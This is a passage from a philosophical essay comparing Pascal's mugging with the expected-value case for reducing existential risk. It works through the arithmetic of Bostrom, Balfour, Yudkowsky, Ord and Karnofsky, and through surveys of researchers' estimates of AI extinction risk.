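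Branwen's conclusion would hold if credence depended on the ratio of reward to price, so that every offer returned, say, 90% of its price on average. But then the same promise would become more believable whenever the mugger asked for more money. Pascal could more simply defend himself by judging the 100 offers together, since one man is making them and is probably honest about all of them or none. That defence works just as well if credence falls faster than the promise grows, so it leaves no reason to prefer a credence that falls in exact proportion.

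Branwen makes a better point, which is that an agent can learn from its losses. If its credence is a little too high and it pays a mugger who doesn't come back, it can lower its credence. It will eventually stop paying, so its total losses are limited. Bostrom's Pascal will know by the end of the next day whether the mugger has come back.

The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell has written a sequel to the dialogue, in which a friend advises Pascal to plan for his own errors. This seems like good advice for someone who makes up his credences during a mugging. Suppose that on reflection Pascal would put his credence at 10^−20, but a persuasive stranger can get him to say 10^−16. By his considered credence, the offer of 10^18 days is worth 0.01 days in expectation, and he would do well to decide in advance to keep his wallet, whatever credence he states later. But if he judges the plan itself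 by expected utility, he still needs a reason why his considered credence should keep falling as fast as the promises grow. The reason would also have to hold when the large number doesn't depend on magic, as in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), where the mugger takes his figures from research on existential risk.

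## The worry that the case for reducing existential risk has the same form

Bostrom wrote part of the research that Balfour's mugger hands over. He made the case for reducing existential risk in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and again in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Between the two, he wrote the dialogue in which the same kind of multiplication leads Pascal to hand over his wallet.

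### From stars to lives

The 2003 paper starts from the energy that stars pour into empty space. Bostrom counted 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies around our own. He took an existing estimate that computers built around one star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and put the human brain at 10^17 or fewer. Those computers could therefore run

(10^13 × 10^42) / 10^17 = 10^38

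human minds at once, so every century in which nobody colonises the supercluster costs about 10^38 lives. For readers who doubt that a computer can have experiences, he repeated the sum with 10^10 flesh-and-blood people around each star. The loss is then more than 10^13 lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom concluded from this that utilitarians should follow the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" rather than develop technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of that length to lower the risk by one percentage point.

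The 2013 paper has the sums that critics usually quote. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, there will be 10^16 future lives of a century each. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, is worth

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

or a hundred million, even if nobody ever leaves the planet.

Bostrom's largest headline figure adds the rest of the reachable universe and minds that run on computers. One star could power 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^25 minds for about 5 billion years, which comes to 5 × 10^34 years of experience. About 2 × 10^19 such stars would bring the total to 10^54 years, or 10^52 lives. He gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, and considers lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10^−20). He writes that this would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion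 lives, which is 10^20 lives. But his own figures give

10^52 × 10^−2 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives

so the published sentence is too low by a factor of ten billion. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed this in a thread called *help me understand this expected value calculation*, where one of them joked about "a minor factor of ten billion".

| Future that humanity could have | Expected lives | Value of lowering the risk by 10^−8 | Reduction worth one life |
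|---|---|---|---|
| On Earth only | 10^16 | 10^8 lives | 10^−16 |
| Biological people across the reachable universe | 10^32 | 10^24 lives | 10^−32 |
| Minds on computers, with a 1% chance that the estimate is right | 10^50 | 10^42 lives | 10^−50 |

The mistake doesn't affect Bostrom's conclusion that one might argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. That is itself a reason for unease, because if the advice stays the same when a number is off by a factor of ten billion, better evidence about that number will hardly ever change it. The argument is still in use. Hilary Greaves writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that anything that lowers these risks by even a tiny amount could plausibly score very highly in expected value.

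### What the two arguments share

In Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger promises Pascal 10^18 happy days, and Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver at one in 10^16. The most cautious estimate of the future in Bostrom's 2013 paper is 10^18 years of human life, which is 365 times larger than the mugger's offer. The smallest reduction in existential risk that the paper considers is 10,000 times smaller than the probability Pascal assigns. Nobody could tell from the numbers alone which of the two arguments is supposed to be absurd.

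Both arguments assume that the value of lives adds up without limit, or at least that any limit is far above the number of lives at stake. Bostrom explicitly assumes that two similar lives have twice the value of one. In 2003 he thought it was enough for some significant part of what we value to add up in this way. But this weaker assumption helps the mugger just as much. If only 1% of what Pascal cares about adds up without limit, the mugger can compensate by promising a hundred times more.

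They also both assume that a life counts the same whenever it is lived. Bostrom thought his conclusion would hold with some discounting of the future, but the rate would have to be tiny. At 1% a year, a billion people on Earth for ever are worth only as much as a billion lives today, and a 10^−8 reduction in risk is worth ten lives instead of a hundred million. A life that begins a million years from now counts for about 10^−4,365 of a present one, so none of the numbers of stars in his papers is large enough to make up for the delay. The mugger can largely avoid the discount by offering more intense happiness tomorrow.

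The most important similarity to Pascal's mugging is that the largest scenario decides the result. Suppose you are 99.9999% sure that computers can never have experiences. The remaining one-in-a-million chance still gives 10^46 expected lives, which is 10^30 times as many as Earth could hold. The computer scenario stops dominating your calculation only if you give it a probability below 10^−36. There are also larger scenarios to consider. In a note, Bostrom mentions a civilisation that saves its energy until the universe has stopped cooling, and could then perform up to 10^121 computations. At 10^17 operations per second, that is enough for about 3 × 10^94 lives, so this scenario outweighs his 10^50 expected lives if you give it a probability above about 3 × 10^−45. Known physics does eventually limit the size of these scenarios, while nothing limits what the mugger can promise. But the limit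 is too high to help someone who thinks a probability of 10^−45 is too small to act on.

Someone who cares only about people who already exist can avoid most of this. Bostrom pointed out that, on her view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. Reducing the risk by 10^−8 is then worth the remaining lives of 60 people, which makes it one good cause among many. But he then argued that she should give at least a 1% chance to some of those people surviving long enough to use the resources of the stars, and they might live for "perhaps billions of subjective years". Even if this was unlikely, he wrote, the size of the benefit could make up for it. A 1% chance of a billion years is an expected 10 million years per person, compared with the 40 that extinction would otherwise take. Bostrom made this argument six years before the dialogue, and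 it is much like the mugger's offer to Pascal, though at far better odds.

### Where they differ

The plainest difference is that, in the case for reducing existential risk, nobody is making an offer. The mugger wants the wallet and, as Baumann objected, picks his number after hearing Pascal's probability. The number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster doesn't depend on how sceptical you are. But the difference isn't complete, because charities that work on existential risk also want money, and a fundraiser can cite 10^52 lives if 10^16 don't persuade you.

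There is also physical evidence for the stakes. Astronomers can estimate how long the Earth will stay habitable and how many galaxies we could reach, and anybody can check their work without trusting a stranger. But the evidence gets weaker as the numbers get larger. The estimate of 10^16 lives on Earth assumes only that people go on living here as they do now, while the estimate of 10^52 lives depends on computers that nobody has built and an unconfirmed theory of consciousness.

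The means of preventing a catastrophe can sometimes be checked as well. Bostrom notes that any state with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids, and engineers can work out whether a given rocket would move a given asteroid. Pascal has no comparable way to check the mugger's claims about the Seventh Dimension. But Bostrom also expects most of the risk in the coming century to come from rather speculative scenarios, to which no rigorous method can assign precise probabilities. He lists machine superintelligence among the biggest risks. The case for reducing risks like that falls somewhere between the asteroid case and the mugger's, and how close it is to either depends on how much one trusts the arguments about the mechanism.

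The size of the stakes is a matter of fact, so evidence can also lower our estimate of it. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes the 10^16 passage at the start of a series on how such estimates have become inflated. One problem is that humanity could survive this century and still die out in a later one. A model on the blog of the Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute at Oxford, takes this into account. It assumes that the risk is r in every century, and that this century is worth v, the next 2v, the one after it 3v, and so on. Lowering this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth fv/r. With a billion lives in this century and a risk of 20%, the most you could gain is five billion lives. An absolute reduction of 10^−8 is one twenty-millionth of the risk, so it is worth 250 lives rather than a hundred million. If every century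 is worth the same, the gain is only fv, or 50 lives.

So the higher you think the risk is, the less you gain by lowering it by a given amount, unless you also expect it to fall later. The mugger's number can't be reduced in this way, because there are no facts about the Seventh Dimension to check it against. But the model's result holds only if you are sure of the model. If there is a one in a thousand chance that humanity will soon be safe for good, the expected number of future lives rises to 10^16 × 10^−3 = 10^13, and the same 10^−8 reduction then saves about 100,000 lives in expectation.

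### The price of a pint

Dylan Balfour tried to build a mugging out of these materials in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. The paper appeared in *Utilitas*, which had also published Bostrom's 2003 paper. In it, a mugger approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks for a pint. The descendant shares the assumptions of Bostrom's Pascal about value, risk and discounting, and is also impartial, caring about strangers' lives as much as his own.

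The mugger says that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will kill everyone within about two years. The brewery that makes the beer also develops vaccines, and it will lose its electricity unless it gets another £2. No other pub sells this beer, and he has left his wallet at home. Pascal thinks there is one chance in a billion that the plague is real and, if it is, one chance in a million that the pint would stop it. He has already read the research on the long-term future and checked it online, and he accepts the figure of 10^16 lives. The pint is therefore worth

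10^−9 × 10^−6 × 10^16 = 10 lives

This version avoids Baumann's objection because Pascal knows the stake before he states his credences. It works even with the leverage penalty, which by itself limits the expected number of lives to about a hundred.

Pascal does find one good reply, which is that humanity could survive the plague and then die out from some other cause. He thinks this 99% certain to happen within the billion years, so the mugger cuts the value of the pint to a tenth of a life. (He calls this 200 days out of a life of 20,000, but a tenth of 20,000 is 2,000, so Balfour's mugger undersells his pint as Bostrom undersold his billionth of a billionth.)

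Pascal concedes too much, because a 99% chance of extinction over ten million centuries is very optimistic. If the risk is constant, it is only about one in two million per century. At 20% per century, humanity could expect about five more centuries, or five billion lives, and the pint would be worth about two and a half hours of one life. If £2 given to an ordinary charity would save a two-thousandth of a life, or ten days, Pascal should not spend his money on the pint unless he thinks there is more than a one in 20,000 chance that humanity will become permanently safe after the plague. Most people would probably accept that the chance is higher than that, so the pint is still the better use of the money.

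A better reply is that Pascal, if he cares about those 10^16 lives, should compare the pint with what else £2 could do for them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a billion pounds spent on vaccines and disease monitoring would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. Then £2 lowers it by 2 × 10^−15 on average, which is twice what he thinks the pint would achieve. When two options protect the same future, its size cancels out of the comparison and only the probabilities matter. A credible programme will therefore usually be a better use of the money than a stranger's improbable story, whether 10^16 or 10^52 lives are at stake.

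That means Pascal doesn't have to buy the pint, but by the same multiplication he now has to give the £2 to the vaccine programme for one chance in 5 × 10^14. So the parallel holds only in part. The absurd part of the mugger's story is the link between the beer and the vaccine, for which Pascal has only the mugger's word, and nobody who funds disease monitoring has to believe anything like that. But someone who objects to acting on any chance of 10^−15, however well founded, will still object to both.

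In the second half of the dialogue, the mugger moves on from the beer and tells Pascal that the future itself will mug him every waking moment. If Pascal drives to one shop, he passes an important diplomatic building and might collide with an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers with an equally silly story in favour of that shop. Its packaging is a soothing blue, while its rival's is a fierce orange, so helping the shop stay in business makes it a little more likely that some future leader will shop there and stay calm. He concludes that he may treat the risks as equal. The mugger replies that they are very unlikely to be exactly equal, and that the smallest difference is enough to decide between the shops.

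On Pascal's figures, with 10^16 lives at stake, a difference in risk of 10^−16 is worth one life. A life of 20,000 days has about 29 million minutes, so a difference of about 3.5 × 10^−24 outweighs one minute of Pascal's time. Nobody can estimate a difference that small, and it makes no sense to count the stories, because the mugger and Pascal can both invent as many as they like. Pascal's best estimate of the difference may well be zero, even though the true difference is not. Unlike Bostrom's Pascal, he has no offer that favours one choice. The weakness of this answer is that some considerations are more than stories. Once he has a real reason, however slight, to think that one shop is safer, the calculation favours driving there.

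The conclusion applies beyond charities for existential risk. Bostrom himself wrote in 2013 that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its effect on existential risk, good or bad, than through the lives themselves. A donor who buys malaria nets and maximises expected value is therefore in the same position as Pascal. To avoid the mugging, she has to drop or limit one of the assumptions she shares with him, such as unbounded value, even though her cause is an ordinary one. The mugger does suggest that Pascal stop maximising expected utility, but Pascal is offended by the idea.

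### How the phrase changed its meaning

People compared the two arguments almost as soon as Pascal's mugging was named. In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging* in October 2007, one person suspected that the problem had to do with ordinary utilitarianism with no discounting and an unbounded future. A joke appeal for the Singularity Institute in the same thread warned that unless the reader gave five dollars, a random man in China would die of a heart attack because friendly AI had arrived too late. A reply objected that this was "not a proper mugging" and supplied one, in which the whole multiverse becomes paperclips because an unfriendly AI arrives first.

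By July 2011 people were making the comparison seriously. In a discussion of *People neglect small probability events*, a commenter wrote that nobody had yet shown why a utility maximiser should refuse such arguments, and that people could reject them only on a strong gut feeling. He thought many critics of the Singularity Institute were doing this without knowing it. The following month Karnofsky published his own objection to large expected-value estimates. Bostrom also acknowledged the problem in a note to the 2013 paper, where he set aside unresolved issues about infinite values and extremely small chances. The paper's references include the dialogue.

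Yudkowsky complained in *Pascal's Muggle*, also from 2013, that the phrase "Pascal's mugging" had become "completely bastardized". People were using it for the feeling of being mugged by any charitable appeal with high stakes, whether or not the probability was low, which made him regret inventing it. He had meant a problem about sums that never converge, which needs numbers like a googolplex. He thought that ordinary claims about the universe we can see should not cause this problem.

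He was right that high stakes alone don't make a mugging. A warning that a bridge will probably collapse under a thousand people isn't one. His point about size is less convincing, because it implies that Bostrom's dialogue, from which most philosophers learned the puzzle, isn't a mugging either. When someone is unwilling to pay for one chance in 10^16, her objection is that the chance is too small to act on, not that an infinite sum may fail to converge. She can make the same objection to a 10^−20 reduction in existential risk, a figure Bostrom himself chose.

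People still use "Pascal's mugging" in the broader sense, and now apply it to work on AI safety. A commenter on *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* pointed out that saying AI is likely to cause a catastrophe doesn't answer this accusation, because the accusation is about the chance that you will be the one to prevent it.

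## The reply that the risks are not tiny

People who call the case for reducing existential risk "just Pascal's wager" often treat the comparison as a refutation. Yudkowsky objected to this in his 18 March 2009 post *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*. He had told someone that if humanity could have an infinite future, losing it would outweigh every finite mistake, and the other person asked whether that was a form of Pascal's wager.

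Yudkowsky answered that a large payoff isn't what is wrong with the wager. The wager fails because the Christian God is a complex hypothesis with a tiny probability, and because of the many-gods objection. Neither fault follows from the size of the reward. He thought that people hear of a large payoff, recognise the pattern and assume that the faults must be there too. His example was cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have just died in the hope that someone can revive them later. He described the usual dismissal as a chain of inferences:

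- Cryonics would have a large payoff if it worked.
- So the argument for it holds up even if the probability is tiny.
- So the probability is tiny.
- So there is no point in thinking about it.

The mistake is to infer that a risk is tiny from the claim that it would matter even if it were tiny. Saying that seat belts would be worth wearing even if crashes were ten times rarer does not imply that crashes are that rare. Yudkowsky grew tired of explaining this, and in a later thread he posted *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS* three times in a row.

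When LessWrong reposted the essay in 2013 as *[SEQ RERUN] The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, one commenter objected that the size of the payoff is the problem, because it overwhelms an unbounded utility function. He doubted that rival gods cancel out, since the existence of Christianity is slight evidence for the Christian God. He was right about an agent with unbounded utility. He also accepted Yudkowsky's narrower point that a large payoff is no reason to dismiss a probability that is low but not tiny. Whether that point helps the case for reducing existential risk depends on the probabilities.

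### What people estimate

For their *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at a July 2008 conference in Oxford to guess the chances of various disasters before 2100. The median answers were 19% for human extinction from any cause and 5% for extinction caused by superintelligent AI. They warned readers to treat these figures with caution because the survey was informal and left out anyone who skipped a question.

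A much larger survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published the year before in one of six leading AI venues, and released the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 2,052 people replied, about 10%, and 1,580 remained after the group removed those invited by mistake. The group asked for the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave at least 10%.

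These figures have weaknesses. The question includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the answers overstate the risk of extinction alone. Nine in ten researchers didn't reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to. But even if everyone who didn't reply had answered zero, the mean would still be above 1%. The answers also depend heavily on how a question is worded. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they put the date for a 50% chance that AI could automate every occupation at 2098.

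Cybernews, an online publication, asked 103 researchers a vaguer question in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. A "major risk" could mean many things, so the poll is weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

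Some people who have worked at the AI companies give similar or higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and doesn't claim they are representative. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks,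 called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

All of these probabilities are far higher than any that Bostrom's Pascal would assign to his mugger's claims. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He admits that this rule could forbid almost anything if someone claimed a big enough disaster, but he thinks the worry isn't relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny".

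But people can easily adjust probability estimates that nobody can check. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), Yudkowsky retells a story in which the physicist Enrico Fermi dismissed a nuclear chain reaction in uranium as a remote possibility. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Yudkowsky could see no physical reason for a figure as low as 10%, and suspected that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's answer, he would have said 1%, or one in ten thousand. Likewise, someone who knows that 10% is high enough to escape the charge of Pascal's mugging has a motive to say 10%.

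### The chance of making the difference

The surveys ask how probable a catastrophe is. A donor who is deciding whether to give needs to know something else, which is her chance of making the difference, meaning the probability that her own contribution prevents the catastrophe. This can be minute even if the risk is large. Suppose, to use invented figures, that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, that a research programme would remove a hundredth of that risk, and that she is one of 10,000 equal contributors. Her chance of making the difference is

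10% × 1% × 1/10,000 = 10^−7

or one in ten million. There is a 90% chance that no catastrophe was coming and a 9.9% chance that it happens in spite of the programme. So a critic can accept that the risk is 10% and still object that she is acting on a tiny probability.

But 10^−7 is a billion times larger than the 10^−16 probability that Pascal gave the mugger, and at that size the argument no longer needs astronomical stakes. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 10^−7 chance of saving them all is worth 800 lives in expectation, without counting future people. A 10^−16 chance is worth less than a millionth of a life, which is why the mugger has to promise so much more. Balfour's Pascal was assumed to pay £4,000 to save a life through an ordinary charity. At that price, saving 800 lives would cost £3.2 million, so a programme offering the 10^−7 chance would compare well with the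 charity if it cost less than that.

The result depends heavily on the figures:

| Risk of extinction | Share of the risk removed | Contributors | Chance of making the difference | Expected lives saved among people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10,000 | 10^−7 | 800 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 10,000 | 10^−9 | 8 |
| 10% | 1% | 10 million | 10^−10 | 0.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 10 million | 10^−14 | 0.00008 |

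The surveys provide evidence only for the first column. Even if every researcher agreed that the risk was 10%, that would not show whether a given programme removes a hundredth of it, a ten-thousandth or nothing. On the figures in the last row, someone who counts only people now alive would do better to give to an ordinary charity unless her contribution cost less than about 30 pence. To defend a contribution that costs more, she would have to count future generations as well, and so rely again on the arithmetic in Bostrom's papers of 2003 and 2013.

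Yudkowsky replies to the critic that contributing a small share of a large effort isn't Pascal's wager. In any big project that either succeeds or fails, each added dollar can account for only a tiny part of the probability of success. He would call it Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone used the large payoff to shut down discussion.

A good reason to judge the effort as a whole is that the contributors' chances add up. If all 10,000 contributors in the example give, together they have a one in a thousand chance of saving everybody. But if 10,000 people hand their wallets to Bostrom's mugger, the chance that he repays any of them is still 10^−16, because every repayment depends on the same story being true.

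However, the same standard could also rule out some efforts to reduce existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in the same essay that people who stake their lives' plans on odds of 1 in 10,000 will almost always fail, however large the prize, and that he rejects multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts even when the subject is existential risk. If the programme in the example removed a thousandth of the risk instead of a hundredth, its chance of preventing a catastrophe would be 1 in 10,000. He expected that people could find better odds, because a planet that faces several dangerous technologies at once should offer some medium-sized chances to help. That empirical claim could be false, in which case his reply would no longer defend the case for reducing existential risk.

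### The comparison with voting

Defenders of work to reduce existential risk often point out that voters act on similar odds. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's Mugging*, the case for reducing existential risk is not fundamentally different from the case for voting, which hardly anyone regards as a mugging. Suppose a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding a national election that affects 100 million people. Her chance is the same as the donor's, and on average her vote decides the outcome for ten people.

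The entry also shows that how small a probability looks depends on how we divide up the risk. An existential risk of 1 in 100 per century is about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. Someone who ignored every probability below one in a billion would have to take the risk seriously when it is measured per century and ignore it when it is measured per minute. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the same forum, suggests 10^−10 as a candidate for where the Pascalian range begins. The donor's 10^−7 is a thousand times larger.

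Voting shows that people don't refuse a one in ten million chance merely because it is small. But the comparison with donating to reduce existential risk fails because the donor's probability rests on weaker evidence. Statisticians can estimate the chance of a tied vote from polls and the margins of many past elections. There is no record of averted extinctions, so the donor's 10^−7 is a product of guesses.

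A vote also counts for the candidate the voter chose, whereas research on AI might increase the danger, for example by helping companies build more powerful systems sooner. If the programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by the stated amount and a 40% chance of raising it by as much, the donor's net contribution falls from 10^−7 to 2 × 10^−8. If the chances are equal, it is zero. And enough votes are certain to win an election, while ten million contributors might not reduce the risk at all.

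People also vote for reasons unrelated to expected value, such as duty or party loyalty, and voting takes an hour or so. Their willingness to vote is therefore weak evidence that they would spend a career on a one in ten million chance, even with much more at stake.

### Calculated risks that are too small to trust

Experts have calculated very small probabilities for some other risks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that we should often treat such risks as larger than the calculations suggest. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound, and write P(X | A) for the probability of X if A is true. Then

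P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that the argument looks solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total is

P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−6

This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

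The chance that the report has a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts make such mistakes even when lives depend on the answer. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one kind of lithium. Price gives the example of the Space Shuttle, whose managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers Richard Feynman surveyed put the rate at about 1 in 100.

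The paper's main case is particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might produce "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to calculate that the risk was below 2 × 10^−9 per year. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. The possibility of error then adds more risk than the calculated figure, unless the chance of disaster given an error is below about one in 1.5 million.

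The argument turned out to have a gap. It relied on the fact that natural collisions haven't destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be here to notice if they had. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected figure was lower, at under 10^−12 per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater.

Ord and colleagues also asked what we would have to believe to accept the Large Hadron Collider. If we allow at most 1,000 expected deaths from an accident that would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the risk must be below 1.5 × 10^−7. If there is one chance in 10,000 that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017),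 one of the physicists who assessed the collider spoke of a probability of less than 10^−40. That number is almost useless for a decision, because even a one-in-a-million chance that his reasoning is wrong, with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it is, gives a risk of 10^−12, which is 10^28 times larger.

Doubts about an argument could just as well lower a probability as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has very little room to fall. An estimate of 10% can fall much further without becoming tiny. If there is a 90% chance that the reasoning behind it is worthless, and the risk in that case is only 0.1%, the overall risk is still about 1.1%. Ord and colleagues applied the same test to their own method, and even with a 90% chance that it is mistaken, the report's one in a billion still rises to about one in ten million.

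Allowing for errors in the calculation doesn't raise every small number in the case for reducing existential risk. It tends to raise a tiny estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, because that probability can't be negative. But a donation might do harm, so errors in estimating its effect could go either way. Someone who hopes that Bostrom's 10^−20 reduction in risk is larger because the calculation may be wrong needs a reason to think that unforeseen effects will more often help than hurt.

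### Whether the same doubt helps the mugger

The mugger can use this formula too. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Pascal's argument that the mugger is lying is flawed and, if it is flawed, one chance in a thousand that the mugger is honest. The chance that he will deliver is then at least one in a million, which is ten billion times the credence that Pascal stated. The mugger in *Pascal's Muggle* tries something similar when he asks whether Yudkowsky could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong only about once.

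Yudkowsky admits that he couldn't. But he denies that this lets him raise the probability of any claim he likes, because his prior probabilities would then add up to more than 1. In a lottery with 131 million combinations, exactly one combination wins, so their probabilities must add up to 1. If someone gives every combination at least a one-in-a-million chance because her reasoning is fallible, the total is at least 131. The mugger's story has even more alternatives, since he might be able to save exactly one person, exactly two, and so on. If she gives a million of these stories a one-in-a-million chance each, she has no probability left for the possibility that he is lying.

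This is a good argument against giving every claim a minimum probability, but it doesn't show that the mugger's own claim is improbable enough. A mugger is likely to name one of a few numbers that are easy to write, such as 3↑↑3, 3↑↑↑3 or 3↑↑↑↑3. Someone could give these claims chances of one in 2 million, one in 4 million, one in 8 million and so on. The total never exceeds one in a million, yet each claim is probable enough that someone maximising expected value would have to pay. Yudkowsky used the leverage penalty to lower the probabilities further. He also thought a hypothesis must meet some condition before you worry that you are overconfident in rejecting it, but he didn't say what the condition was.

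Ord and colleagues suggest a possible condition when they answer the objection that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They say that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to end in disaster, so the expected losses balance. With the collider, by contrast, physicists could describe how a black hole might swallow the Earth, and then look for evidence that it wouldn't.

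This balance doesn't have to be exact, unlike the one the mugger's victim needs. With 6.5 billion lives at risk, a 10^−16 difference in probability between dropping the pencil and holding on to it changes the expected number of deaths by less than a millionth.

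## Karnofsky's 2011 reply: shrink large and uncertain estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (18 August 2011), Holden Karnofsky argued that doubts about a calculation should lower a huge estimate of benefit, and by much more than most people expect, although such doubts tend to raise a tiny estimate of risk.

GiveWell preferred charities with strong evidence. Some donors thought it should instead calculate each charity's expected benefit per dollar and pick the highest, however rough the figures. Karnofsky had met many people who used this method to argue that charities working against human extinction must be the best, since "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough to put them first. He objected that the method gives a guess the same weight as a measurement. For example, if you could save a drowning child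 by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guessed wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives, the method implies that you should let the child drown and fund the research.

Karnofsky thought restaurant reviews showed the mistake most clearly. Most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. To account for small numbers of reviews, BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer's total, each at the site's average of 3.66 stars. By the same formula, the restaurant with three reviews drops to 3.97 stars and the one with 200 only to 4.70.

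### The formula

For charities, Karnofsky replaced the number of reviews with the likely size of the error in the impact estimate. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics.

Suppose that the good done by different actions follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. This is the prior. Someone now estimates that one action is worth X, and the errors in such estimates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². By Bayes' rule, the probability that the true value is v is proportional to the prior at v multiplied by the chance of getting the estimate X if v is true:

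e^(−v²/2) × e^(−(X − v)²/(2s²))

The product is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak, where the slope of the exponent is zero:

−v + (X − v)/s² = 0, which gives v = X/(1 + s²)

The adjusted value is therefore X/(1 + s²). An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 5, and with an error of 10 it shrinks to about 0.1. If several independent estimates agree, the error variance is divided by their number, so a hundred estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, would bring the adjusted value back up to 5. This is why Karnofsky put much more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of argument support.

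### What the formula does to the mugger

The mugger gives no evidence, so Karnofsky assumed that the error in the mugger's claim, s, is as large as the claim, X. The adjusted value is then X/(1 + X²), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for 10 and about 0.001 for 1,000. For a claim of 3↑↑↑3 it is just under 1/(3↑↑↑3). By this formula, a threat to one person should worry you more than a threat to a hundred, and a threat to 3↑↑↑3 people should hardly worry you.

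Karnofsky contrasted this with the more familiar caution of allowing a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless. A claimed value of X then still has an expected value of 0.0001X, and the mugger can make X as large as he likes. In a comment on the post, Toby Ord mentioned *Probing the Improbable*, which allows for a 90% chance that its own argument is mistaken. Karnofsky replied that this was one of the methods he opposed. Ord answered that the paper was consistent with Bayesian probability but didn't assume a normal prior, or a log-normal one (a bell curve for the logarithm of impact), because neither was correct for a case like the mugger's.

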